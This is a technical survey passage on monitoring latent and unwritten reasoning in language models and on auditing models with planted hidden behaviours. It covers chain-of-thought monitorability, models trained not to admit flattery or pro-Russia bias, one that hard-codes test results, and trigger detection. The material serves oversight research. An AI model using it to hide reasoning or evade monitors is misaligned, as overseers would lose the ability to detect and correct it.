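An ordinary model reduces its final activation to a single token, and the next position starts from that token's vector. Coconut and CODI, two latent reasoning methods, skip the reduction. If hₜ is the last layer's activation at position t, the next input is

ordinary model: xₜ₊₁ = the vector of the token chosen from hₜ

Coconut: xₜ₊₁ = hₜ

CODI: xₜ₊₁ = MLP(hₜ)

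where the MLP is a small extra network. In both methods, a marker starts the latent reasoning, the model runs a fixed number of latent steps, and a second marker returns it to ordinary text for the answer.

Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. Coconut starts as a model that writes out its steps, and training replaces these with latent steps in stages until no written steps are left. CODI trains one model as both a teacher that writes out the solution and a student that uses latent steps. Training makes the student's activation just before the answer more like the teacher's.

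Looped models repeat passes through the same layers instead of adding positions. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs. In Ouro, the prompt enters once and each pass f works on the result h of the previous pass, so h ← f(h). Huginn starts from random noise and receives the encoded prompt e again at every pass, so h ← f(h, e).

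Looped models can also write a chain of thought, but its length is a poor measure of how much computation happens in the loop. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) ran Ouro models with different numbers of passes on eight tasks. On most tasks, the text stayed about the same length regardless of the number of passes. Going from four passes to eight changed how well a monitor could read the models, but these changes did not correlate significantly with changes in length.

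### Stopping the reasoning early

Before trying to decode a latent step, a researcher should check that the answer depends on it. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) reports this check for Coconut and CODI versions of two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, each using six latent steps. The tests used three data sets. GSM8k-Aug contains arithmetic word problems, while PrOntoQA and ProsQA ask whether something belongs to a category, given a chain of rules such as "every cat is a mammal".

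The check inserts the end marker early, after zero to five latent steps, and compares the resulting answer with the one the model gives after all six. Suppose the answers after 0 to 6 steps are 50, 90, 70, 40, 70, 70 and 70. The model first gives its final answer after two steps but settles on it only after four, so the last two steps do not change the answer.

On the two logic data sets, the latent models rarely needed any latent steps to reach a stable answer, while models that wrote their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it. Coconut's developers had earlier converted its latent steps into word probabilities and suggested that the model was exploring several paths at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's result contradicts that account, since the model usually gives the same answer without the steps, and it also means that explaining the steps would not explain the answers on these data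 sets. They allow that the model may do some kind of search while it processes the prompt, or when it has all six steps available.

The steps had looked important because models that used them were more accurate. These are the accuracies of models trained separately for each way of answering:

| Way of answering | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama | ProsQA, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
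| Immediately | 16.8% | 30.1% | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| After written steps | 41.6% | 59.4% | 74.2% | 95.2% |
| After latent steps, Coconut | 33.1% | 35.7% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| After latent steps, CODI | 42.2% | 56.0% | 81.6% | 99.0% |

On ProsQA, GPT-2 trained with Coconut scores 22 points higher than GPT-2 trained to answer immediately. However, the latent-reasoning models had trained on worked solutions, which the immediate-answer models never saw. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained further models that could each answer in all three ways, so that the training was identical. On both logic data sets, immediate answers were exactly as accurate as latent reasoning in the Coconut versions and within 0.4 points of it in the CODI versions, so the earlier advantage had come from the training.

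On arithmetic, stopping early did change the answers, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe then decoded the steps. Their models with identical training give some reason for caution. Latent reasoning beat immediate answers by 5.9 points in one of the four, and in the other three the scores differed by at most 2.4 points. Answers may change because a model trained to take six steps makes mistakes when the end marker arrives after two, which is an unfamiliar input. An unchanged answer is therefore strong evidence that the steps are unnecessary, but a changed answer is weaker evidence that they contain the calculation.

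### Decoding the steps on arithmetic

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to each latent step and kept the ten most likely tokens. They then searched backwards from the answer, checking whether the numbers used in each step of a known solution appeared before that step's result. In one problem, someone completes 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model has to find the total time. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In a Coconut model, 30, 40 and 70 were each the most likely token at one of the positions, in that order.

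The search found a complete solution for up to 65–93% of correct answers, depending on the model, and for a smaller share of wrong ones. Some of these matches may be due to chance, because the search can use ten tokens at every position and accepts any of up to ten solutions per question. Running it with the solutions to unrelated questions would show how many matches to expect by chance.

A second method does not require a known solution and is harder to pass by chance. It proposes steps based on the decoded tokens, then changes the prompt and checks whether the tokens change accordingly. If the question has 6 crosswords instead of 3, the 30 should become 60 and the 70 should become 100. This method produced a verified solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. An auditor investigating a mistake will therefore often get no explanation, although the lack of one is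 a sign that the answer may be wrong.

Longer calculations are harder to read. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models on a task with known intermediate values:

s₁ = x₁

sₜ = sₜ₋₁xₜ + 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50

With inputs 3, 4 and 5, s₂ is 13 and s₃ is 66, which leaves 16. On problems of this length, the logit lens gave s₂ an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at each of the six latent steps.

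The model did not need s₂ at every one of the six latent steps. Liang and Pan corrupted x₂ and patched in the correct activation at one position at a time. Accuracy recovered fully when they patched the marker that starts the reasoning, by about 80% at the first latent step and 70% at the second, and not at all at later steps. When they blocked attention instead, access to any one of the first four latent steps was enough to restore most of the accuracy. The single patches probably understate the importance of the third and fourth steps, because the corrupted value remains at earlier positions. Neither test showed a role for the last two steps, even though s₂ was readable there too.

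With four or more operations, only the last one or two intermediate values were reliably readable. Liang and Pan attribute this to the arithmetic. If xₜ is 10, previous values of 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the model doesn't have to keep track of which it had. When the divisor is a prime number, multiplying by anything other than zero never gives two different values the same result, so all the earlier inputs continue to matter. With a prime divisor, the readable values weakened or vanished, and accuracy fell. When a lens finds no intermediate values, the model may not have needed them or may have failed to compute them, and accuracy helps to distinguish these cases.

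### Huginn and LOTUS

Huginn is a harder case. According to Olszowiec and colleagues' summary, Lu and colleagues looked for intermediate results in it in 2025 and found no clear latent chain of thought. Their readings oscillated and depended on which layer of the looped block they came from.

Huginn's later passes affect its output, so early stopping does not resolve this case. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded the most likely token after every pass in eight looped models. In six of them, the top choice had settled for 76–89% of answer tokens after one pass. In Huginn, it had settled for only 33%, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 of the 16 passes. Huginn's top choice also changed more often on harder sums, from 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers to 1.7 with three-digit numbers.

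The figures for the other six models do not show that their later passes are unnecessary. Most tokens in an answer are easy to predict, and the few that change in later passes may include the numbers that matter. The measurement also gave each model the text it had already written using all its passes. A model limited to one pass could make an early mistake and then build on it.

The lenses may be unreliable on Huginn. Olszowiec and colleagues cite Blayney and colleagues, who found that each layer in Huginn's block settles into its own fixed state, which could make the readings alternate from layer to layer. They also cite Wang and Reid, who found that the Jacobian lens worked across only about two passes in Huginn and failed at the boundaries between passes in Ouro. Lu and colleagues' result could therefore mean that Huginn has no intermediate values, or that it has them in a form these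 lenses cannot read. Shalev Merin's result on Ouro is similarly ambiguous, because the probes could read a sum that the model may not have used.

Developers can avoid some of this doubt by training a model to keep its latent steps readable. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, do so with a method called LOTUS. It places a fixed number of blocks of latent tokens between the question and the answer, then passes all of them through the model several times in parallel. The training loss has two parts:

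L = L_answer + λ L_step

L_answer measures errors in the answer. L_step compares each latent token, converted into vocabulary scores, with the matching token of a written solution. For the puzzle question, the first block should decode to "10 × 3 = 30".

With Llama 3.2 3B, LOTUS came within one point of the accuracy of written reasoning on a standard set of school maths problems, and its thinking phase was 2.5 times faster. Converting the latent tokens into words recovered most of the expected steps. L_step rewards this, so the result is not surprising, and it does not establish that the answer depends on the readable part. The model generates its answer from the full activations, not the words, and the activations may carry other information. A more informative result is that the latent tokens gave some probability to valid alternative steps that were not in the training solutions. A direct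 test of whether the answer depends on the readable part would be to change the 30 inside a latent block to 60 and check whether the answer changes from 70 to 100.

Training may also explain the contrast with Huginn. Coconut, CODI and LOTUS all learned from written solutions, so their latent steps could correspond to the written ones. Huginn's developers trained it with a random number of passes, so that it would reach the right next token from any starting state. That objective does not favour intermediate states that people can read. This explanation is a guess, because the models also differ in size, design and the tasks researchers tried.

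### Ordinary models that answer without writing steps

Even without latent tokens, a model can leave steps out of its written reasoning, because its layers can carry out several steps before it writes anything. Researchers measure how much a model can do this way by forbidding it to write any reasoning and asking for the answer immediately. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models this way, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. One of its two measures of difficulty was the average time people take to solve a question. A model's 50% time horizon is the human solving time at which the model gets half the questions right.

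*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which AISI ran tests of this kind on maths problems. Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before could do this with problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

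The minutes measure the difficulty of the problem. The model did not necessarily do 40 minutes' worth of human reasoning in its activations, since it may recognise a type of problem that a student has to work through. Redwood Research treats such horizons as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could do without revealing it, because a different set-up might draw out more. However, the figure could be too high if the problems are familiar to the model.

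*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* separately gives a similar 50% horizon, probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test suite. The post also cites an AISI estimate of 30 minutes for maths, somewhat below the later estimate of 40. Using data up to April 2026, the same writers had predicted that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

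Ordinary progress in pretraining may be enough to lengthen these horizons. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, found that base models with lower perplexity reason better without written steps. A base model is one that has finished pretraining but has had no further training. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text:

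perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. If it gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options each time.

Pretraining works by reducing this number, so developers improve models' unwritten reasoning whether or not they intend to. Wang, Low and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up, though they call the ability to reason without text an imperfect proxy for that difficulty. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the relationship and asks all the leading laboratories to publish it for their own models.

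Architecture, rather than pretraining, may be the main reason for Astra's jump. The OpenAI study found that some architectural changes also improve reasoning without text, and draganover cites a report by the news site The Information that Astra is a looped transformer. If so, it belongs with Ouro and Huginn, and the extra passes may account for much of the rise from 6 minutes to 40. Astra's marked improvement on tasks that require many steps in sequence, such as following a chain of look-ups, would fit this explanation. The published horizons do not separate the effects of architecture and pretraining.

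An auditor who relies on written reasoning can apply the early-stopping check to ordinary models too, by cutting the reasoning short or forbidding it. If the model still gives the same answer, it did not need the missing text, and the absence of a step from its written reasoning is weak evidence that it never took that step. The result applies only to the task tested. It also measures what the model can do without writing, which may differ from how much it leaves out when free to write.

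## How the training method changes what the tools find

When developers introduce the same bias into two models in different ways, a tool may detect it in one but not the other, even if the models have the same architecture and show the bias equally often. Researchers study this problem with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. Because the researchers know what a tool should find, they can count how often it succeeds.

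### Ways to plant a behaviour

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further by having it imitate example texts. These are often demonstrations, which are chats where an assistant shows the behaviour being trained. Training on synthetic documents is also supervised fine-tuning, but the examples are invented articles or reports that describe the behaviour or state a false fact as true. Preference training, commonly done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

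Most model organisms are made by narrow fine-tuning, where nearly all the data concern the planted behaviour. This takes little compute, but a commercial model would pick up an unwanted behaviour differently, during months of training on many kinds of text.

### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each one and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts, then averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

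δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

The activation differences revealed the planted behaviour even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the team converted the differences into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model. One model had been trained on false facts about cakes. When the team added the difference (δ) to its activations, it answered a request for a joke with a baking method.

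The team then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and let it ask both versions of the model five questions. The agent identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the model organisms. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can predict all of them slightly better by always leaning towards cake-related words, and nothing in the data penalises it for doing so elsewhere. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation that lies along δ with the original model's:

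h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

If δ were (1, 0), for example, the first number would come from the original model and the second from the fine-tuned one. The replacement made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text, which fits the explanation. The Gemma model did not improve on web text, but replacing unrelated directions also disrupted it, so that result is hard to interpret.

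A tool can therefore do well on narrow model organisms by detecting what the fine-tuning data were about. This may not help it find a behaviour that emerged during broad training, since ordinary chat fine-tuning left little or no readable trace in the same tests. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the traces, even at one part in ten. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general topic.

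### Activation oracles

One tool that researchers have tested mainly on model organisms is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of the model under study for this purpose. The prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the second layer, the software adds the activation v that the researcher wants to understand to the placeholder's own activation h:

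h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The software scales v to the same length as h before adding it. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the software adds v divided by 20.

The training set had about a million examples, which were questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activation. All the activations came from the original model, but the team used the oracle on fine-tuned copies of it. On models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, the oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. It matched or beat the best alternative of any kind on three of four auditing tasks.

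An activation oracle gives an answer whether or not the activation contains one. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) classed 49% of the answers in one test as vague or generic. When the oracle was asked what answer a model was about to give to an arithmetic problem, it kept answering 10 and 12, even when the right answer was −8369.

A correct answer can be misleading too, because the oracle may have reconstructed the nearby text from the activation and answered from that. To test this, Jakkli and colleagues took 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that a model had written while solving complete problems, and collected activations for the same phrases while the model worked on versions with necessary information missing. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases, even though the model's situation had changed.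 The oracle also inherits the original model's knowledge, so it may answer a question about a well-known topic without using the activation at all.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved an oracle's training by using the target model's own reasoning as data, with questions that are hard to answer from the nearby text. The oracle became less vague and invented fewer details, though it still did so often. Repeated sampling is an easy safeguard. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were right. Among answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer.

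Bauer and colleagues also argue that earlier tests understated how well oracles perform. Some oracles answer "No" to almost everything, so their accuracy is at chance even if they tend to give "Yes" a higher probability when it is correct. On a task about detecting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. This bias may not explain the earlier sycophancy result from Jakkli and colleagues, who reported an AUC of only 0.60 on a different task.

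### The Model Organism Lottery

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a tool's success depends on the way researchers plant a behaviour. The study used two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and three harmless behaviours: treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes, and mentioning submarines whenever a military subject comes up.

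They planted each behaviour with seven training methods. In six, they fine-tuned a finished model on demonstrations, documents or DPO pairs, with or without an equal amount of ordinary data. In the seventh, integrated DPO, they repeated OLMo's original preference training after changing or adding less than 2.5% of its roughly 378,000 pairs. This imitates how a model picks up a behaviour during normal post-training. The imitation is less close for Gemma, because they added OLMo's preference training to a model that Google had already finished.

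This gives 42 models. Another 14 repeat the cake experiments with the training data in a different order, and five use regenerated submarine data, for a total of 61.

A behaviour is easier to detect in a model that shows it more often, so the team adjusted the amount of training until the models for each behaviour showed it about equally often. In OLMo, the rates on relevant prompts were 23–31% for the cake facts, 9–15% for Italian food and 75–81% for submarines. The average on unrelated prompts was 0.14%. The team left the document-trained submarine models out of the main results because a language model could often guess the behaviour from their ordinary outputs alone.

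They tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, mostly on the difference between each model's activations and those of an earlier version without the behaviour. For oracles and steering, a language model that had not been told the behaviour had to guess it from the results. The test for the lenses was easier, because a judge who knew the behaviour picked out the relevant words among the top 100 and added up their probabilities.

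Integrated DPO was the only training method with a fairly consistent effect. Its models had the lowest or second-lowest oracle and steering scores in almost every comparison. Oracles identified the behaviour 10.8% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% across all seven training methods.

The ranking of the other methods varied with the behaviour. The table shows the logit lens results for OLMo from the better of the last two layers.

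| Training method | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.2% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed with ordinary data | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.1% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 0.01% | 0.01% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.02% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.01% | excluded |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.02% | excluded |

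Many of the smaller figures are no higher than what the lens scores on models with a different behaviour, so they count as noise. Even so, the lens worked best on document-trained models for the cake facts, while its results on document-trained models were among its worst for Italian food. The Jacobian lens gave broadly similar results, partly because the two lenses are identical at the last layer.

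The choice of layer also mattered. In the unmixed demonstration model for submarines, relevant words had a total probability of 0.04% at layer 7, 0.3% at layer 14 and 68.7% at layer 15, the last. This model had the lowest score of the five submarine models at layer 14 and the highest at layer 15. Steering worked better at the middle layer for Italian food but at later layers for submarines. Oracles worked at both layers tested, and although one layer often did much better than the other, neither was consistently better. An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour cannot tell in advance which layer to use, and would have to try several.

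All the logit lens scores in the table require a comparison with the earlier version of the model. When the team applied the lens to the fine-tuned OLMo models alone, the total probability of relevant words did not exceed 0.1% at any layer. Outside auditors often cannot make this comparison because they have no version of a commercial model that they know to be free of the behaviour.

### Ordinary data and distillation

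Mixing in ordinary data did not reliably hide the behaviour. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' finding that mixing consistently weakened the traces.

One possible reason is that Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that mixed and unmixed models showed the behaviour equally often, while Minder and colleagues kept the number of fine-tuning examples fixed. In Minder and colleagues' Llama model, mixing also weakened the false beliefs, so there was less for the tools to find. Weaker beliefs cannot be the full explanation, because their Qwen and Gemma models kept more of the beliefs and still lost most of the trace.

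Distillation had a larger effect. The team trained 96 students on the outputs of these models, or of models prompted to show the behaviour. Each student had a different base model from its teacher. Although students showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, oracles identified it in only 16.3% of attempts on students of trained teachers. The figure was 5.6% for students of DPO-trained teachers, compared with 21.7% for students of teachers trained on documents and 28.9% for students of teachers trained on demonstrations. The other three tools, which the team tried on some of the students, showed similar declines.

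Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original fine-tuning data have an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace in the model. A student learns the behaviour only from text in its teacher's usual style, so it may not pick up that trace. They did not test this explanation. The behaviour was easier for the tools to read in students of the prompted teachers, which suggests that distillation does not always hide a behaviour. However, some of these students also showed the behaviour more on unrelated prompts.

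The source of the training data also affected what the tools found. When the team replaced adapted human-preference data with fully synthetic data for the submarine models, the tools generally found less, even though the models mentioned submarines about as often. Changing the order of the data made little difference, but the team checked this only on the cake facts, where most scores were already too low to vary much.

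The study's main limit is the size of its models. One billion parameters is tiny by current standards and probably too few for behaviours such as strategic deception. Size may also affect the tools. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines, and a 1B model may be poor at describing what an activation contains. The traces that Minder and colleagues found in models of up to 32 billion parameters make it likely that training effects persist in larger models, but the rankings and percentages may not. Integrated DPO also changes only one stage of post-training, and Szablewski and colleagues predict that behaviours from earlier stages will be harder to find.

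### AuditBench and the use of tools by agents

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used either demonstrations or documents to plant one of 14 behaviours in each copy of the model, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained each copy not to admit its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

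An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and one correct guess counted as success. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful additions used a second language model to write many varied prompts and did not involve the investigated model's internals. They raised success to between 52% and 58%.

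The value of tools that use the model's internals depended on how the model was trained. The table averages the results for five of these tools: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and two kinds of steering.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against admitting it | Change in success compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | about 0 |
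| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had document training and the weaker training against admission. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had demonstration training and the stronger training against admission. Looking inside the model made the agent slightly worse on half of the models, but a developer who tested tools only on the easiest group would conclude that it helps.

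The comparison between documents and demonstrations is less controlled than in the Lottery study, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not match how strongly the models showed each behaviour, and half of their demonstration data was ordinary chat. The advantage of document training may therefore come partly from stronger behaviour or less diluted data.

They also found that tools whose output contained good evidence did not always help the agent, and they call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent did not use the tool. For example, the agent never tried plain text completion, where the model continues a text outside the chat format, in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

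Other tools distracted the agent. For example, steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the agent then pursued. Its overall success rate with this tool was 22.3%, well below its rate with chat alone.

The agent could also have the right evidence but fail to form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder gave the agent a strong hint by finding features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent followed up with generic coding questions and puzzles. It did better with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. On the document-trained version, features related to AI governance raised its success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16, and an activation oracle raised it to 14 of 16.

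The size of this gap depends on the investigator as well as the tool. Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available, and a better agent might use the same output more effectively. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

### Tools built for one version and used on another

Building an activation oracle, sparse autoencoder or lens takes effort, so researchers often build one for a single checkpoint (a saved version of a model) and reuse it on later ones. An activation oracle can succeed on a fine-tuned copy of the model it was built for, and recent evidence suggests that the mismatch between the two models is part of the reason. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier presented this success as a sign that the oracle generalises well.

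In August 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues, who also ran the Lottery study, trained one oracle on a model that already favoured Italian food and another on a model that already mentioned submarines. The Italian-food oracle rarely reported the preference for Italian food, whichever training method had produced it, but it detected the submarine behaviour about as well as an oracle trained on a neutral model did. The submarine oracle showed the reverse pattern, so each oracle mainly missed the behaviour of the model it was trained on.

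The team repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B models trained to hide a secret word. Oracles trained on these models were much worse at finding their own model's word than an oracle trained on the original Gemma. They also tended to do worse on the other models' words, perhaps because all the models had learned to hide a word.

Fornasiere and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Suppose the activation for a prompt x is

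a(x) = m + c(x) + d(x)

where m is the model's average activation, c(x) is the part related to Italian food, and d(x) is specific to the prompt. The oracle's training questions are about the content of the prompt, so the right answers depend on d(x). If c(x) is present throughout training and never affects an answer, the oracle learns to ignore it. An oracle trained on a neutral model has never encountered c(x), so it has not learned to ignore it. The team presents this as an intuition and has not tested it directly.

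Rebuilding an activation oracle on the latest checkpoint can make it worse, whereas Duan could usually repair probes by retraining them on the updated model. The labels used to train a probe specify the property it should detect, but an oracle's training has no such signal for a behaviour that nobody has yet identified.

An auditor could avoid the problem by building the oracle on an early checkpoint, but only if the behaviour appeared after that checkpoint. If it arose during pretraining, there may be no usable checkpoint without it. Fornasiere and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which the oracle's own model fully expressed the behaviour, and it is unclear how much a weaker or gradually acquired behaviour would matter. They recommend that researchers also report how well an oracle works when it is built on the exact model under investigation.

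The evidence on reusing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is harder to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues applied SAEs made for the original Llama to their fine-tuned copies and found little overall benefit. Szablewski and colleagues applied one made for the original Gemma to 12 of their models. On unrelated prompts, the share of relevant features exceeded the noise threshold in only one model, at 6.2% against 5.7%. On prompts about military subjects, all five submarine models exceeded the threshold, but an auditor would have to know the subject already to choose those prompts.

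Neither team trained new SAEs on the fine-tuned models, so the weak results could come from the change of checkpoint or from the SAEs themselves. The Dream experiments did compare reused SAEs with newly trained ones, and the reused SAEs mostly worked. But those experiments measured reconstruction and steering, and an SAE could do well on both while missing a rare behaviour that fine-tuning had added.

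Quantization rarely harmed the probes Duan tested, but that result may not carry over to oracles or SAEs, because they extract much more from an activation than the single property a probe detects.

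## How to test whether a method works on a particular model

A method's success on one model, training method or checkpoint does not reliably predict its success on another, so researchers need to test it on the model they want to analyse. The table lists five tests in the order to run them, starting with those that need the fewest resources. This order also matters because an early failure can make the later results meaningless.

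| Step | What goes in | What counts as failure | What a pass cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the plumbing | The same prompts, run with and without the analysis code | The outputs differ by more than rounding error, or the code reads the wrong layer, token or prompt format | That the method's assumption holds |
| 2. Run null models | Versions of the model without the learned structure | The method finds about as much as it does in the real model | That the method would detect real structure |
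| 3. Run positive controls | Models with the same architecture and similar training, in which researchers have planted a known feature | The method misses too many of the planted cases | The detection rate for other kinds of feature |
| 4. Compare methods | The same question, put to a simple baseline and to a method with different assumptions | The baseline does as well, or the second method gives a conflicting answer that nobody can explain | That the answer is right, since both methods could be wrong |
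| 5. Change the inputs | Positive controls on the kinds of input the method will meet in use | The detection rate falls | How the method does on inputs nobody tried |

The sixth step is to report one of three verdicts: "works", "does not work" or "cannot be judged".

### Checking the plumbing

Some libraries for recording and changing activations, such as TransformerLens, rewrite each architecture so that all models have the same layout. Dumas warns that the rewritten model can differ numerically from the original. Other libraries attach to the original code, which preserves its behaviour, but an update can then break experiments, as one did with the Qwen and Llama experiments. Reading attention weights can also require a slower version of the attention code, so the comparison should use the same settings as the analysis.

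Matching outputs do not show that the code reads the right place, because reading an activation does not change the output. Two swaps help check this. Replacing an activation with itself should leave the output unchanged. Replacing the whole residual stream after one layer, at every position, with the stream from another prompt of the same length should produce the other prompt's output. If it doesn't, the code is probably writing to the wrong place. In Huginn, the researcher must also replace the encoded prompt, because it enters at every pass.

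Tokens cause a similar problem. A vocabulary often has one token for "London" with a space before it, while "London" without the space may start with the token "Lon". Code that looks up only one version can report a tiny probability for an answer the model is very likely to give. Dumas's library therefore tracks the first token of both versions. The prompt format also matters, since a feature found in chat-formatted text may not carry over to ordinary text.

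### Comparing with null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test that works for any method with a numerical score. The researcher runs the method on the real model and on B null models, then calculates

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 null models matches the real score, p is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just below the usual 5% threshold. If one does match, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. A researcher who tests 12 layers and reports the best one needs a stricter threshold. Dividing 5% by 12 gives about 0.4%, and reaching a p that low requires at least 239 null models.

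The paper applied this test to probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations. Probes on every layer clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the input tokens and remains even when the layers' weights are random.

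The null model determines what the test can show. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference. Randomising the layers but keeping the trained input vectors tests whether the layers add anything to them. In Pythia-160M, a probe could predict the coordinates of places from the input vectors alone with an R² of about 0.45. Passing these vectors through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38, and the trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones. Randomly rotating the activations is a useful null for claims about single neurons but not for linear probes, because rotation preserves all the information a linear probe can use.

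### Planting enough positive controls

A positive control should resemble the real case in both architecture and how the model learned the feature, since narrow fine-tuning can make a behaviour unrealistically easy to find. The researcher should also confirm from the model's behaviour that it learned the planted feature. Otherwise, the method may find nothing because the feature is absent.

If the method's true detection rate is r, and the planted cases are independent, the chance that it finds all n of them is rⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

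rⁿ = 0.05, so r = 0.05^(1/n)

For ten cases this gives 0.74. A method that detects only 74% of such cases would still find all ten about one time in twenty. The last column below uses the earlier inspection example, in which 10% of models have a fault and the method wrongly flags 5% of those without one.

| Planted cases | Lower bound if the method finds all | Lower bound if it misses one | Chance of a fault after a clean result, at the bound for finding all |
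|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 61% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% | 1.6% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% | 0.6% |

Ten cases give only weak support for a strong claim that the method works, but they can be enough to show that it fails. If the method finds none of the ten, the 95% upper bound on its detection rate is 26%.

These bounds apply only to cases like the planted ones. If a team plants the same trigger phrase in 59 models with nearly the same training data, it has something closer to one independent case than to 59. No number of planted triggers can give a detection rate for a behaviour that arises during pretraining.

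A negative finding doesn't count as evidence if the method failed its positive control. Suppose an auditor finds no trigger phrase in a state-space model, then learns that the method also misses triggers planted in models of that kind. The auditor should have expected a clean result whether or not the model had a trigger, so the result isn't evidence for or against one. If the chance of a trigger was 10% before the inspection, it is still about 10%.

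A method that misses most cases can still be right about those it finds. If it finds nothing in null models but finds a trigger in the real model, that trigger deserves investigation.

### A baseline and a second method

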